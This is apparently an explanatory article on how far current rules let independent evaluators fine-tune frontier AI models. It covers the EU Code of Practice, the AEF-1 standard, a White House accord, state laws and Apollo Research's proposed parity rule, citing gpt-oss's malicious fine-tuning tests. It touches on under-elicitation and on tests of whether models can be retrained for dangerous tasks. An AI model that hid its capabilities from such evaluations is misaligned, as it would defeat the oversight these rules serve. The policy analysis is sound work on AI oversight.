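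The European Commission's Code of Practice comes closest to addressing fine-tuning. It names fine-tuning as one way for a company to avoid under-elicitation, but this does not give outside evaluators permission to fine-tune the company's models.

According to Apollo Research, the Code treats access as adequate for a company's in-house evaluators when it covers the model's chain of thought and, where appropriate, its activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind a model's token probabilities). For outside evaluators, the Code calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues say it doesn't specify what this means in practice, although it does set at least 20 business days as a suitable length for most evaluations.

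The Code allows three standards of appropriate access, called "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to their own three levels of access. On their reading, a company could meet the first standard by giving outsiders only black-box access, while the second would include fine-tuning on custom data. They expect the standards to change, and regulators haven't necessarily adopted their interpretation. Apollo wants the authorities to issue guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access, which suggests that the current wording doesn't settle this.

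AEF-1, a voluntary standard, is more flexible. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators could use that wording to argue for fine-tuning access whenever they are testing a claim about resistance to retraining, but the argument would be weaker for a test of how the released model treats ordinary users.

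The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as allowing independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could do that without letting anyone train its models. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for the accord.

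State law doesn't seem to offer evaluators a clearer route. Apollo says shallow access could undermine the aims of California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but it doesn't cite either law as giving evaluators a right to fine-tune. For federal action, it looks to government purchasing, where the 2026 defence authorisation act could support standard evaluations of AI systems for high-stakes use. A government customer could make fine-tuning access for its evaluators a condition of the contract.

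Apollo also proposes a rule of parity, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. For gpt-oss, this would have entitled outside evaluators to run malicious fine-tuning themselves, or something close to it, whereas OpenAI only asked them to review its methods. But parity gives outsiders no right to fine-tune the model on a dangerous task if the developer never does so, and it could even discourage the developer from doing so. A rule based on what the developer claims about its model would avoid that problem. A company that says its model can't be retrained to do something dangerous would have to let an outside evaluator try.
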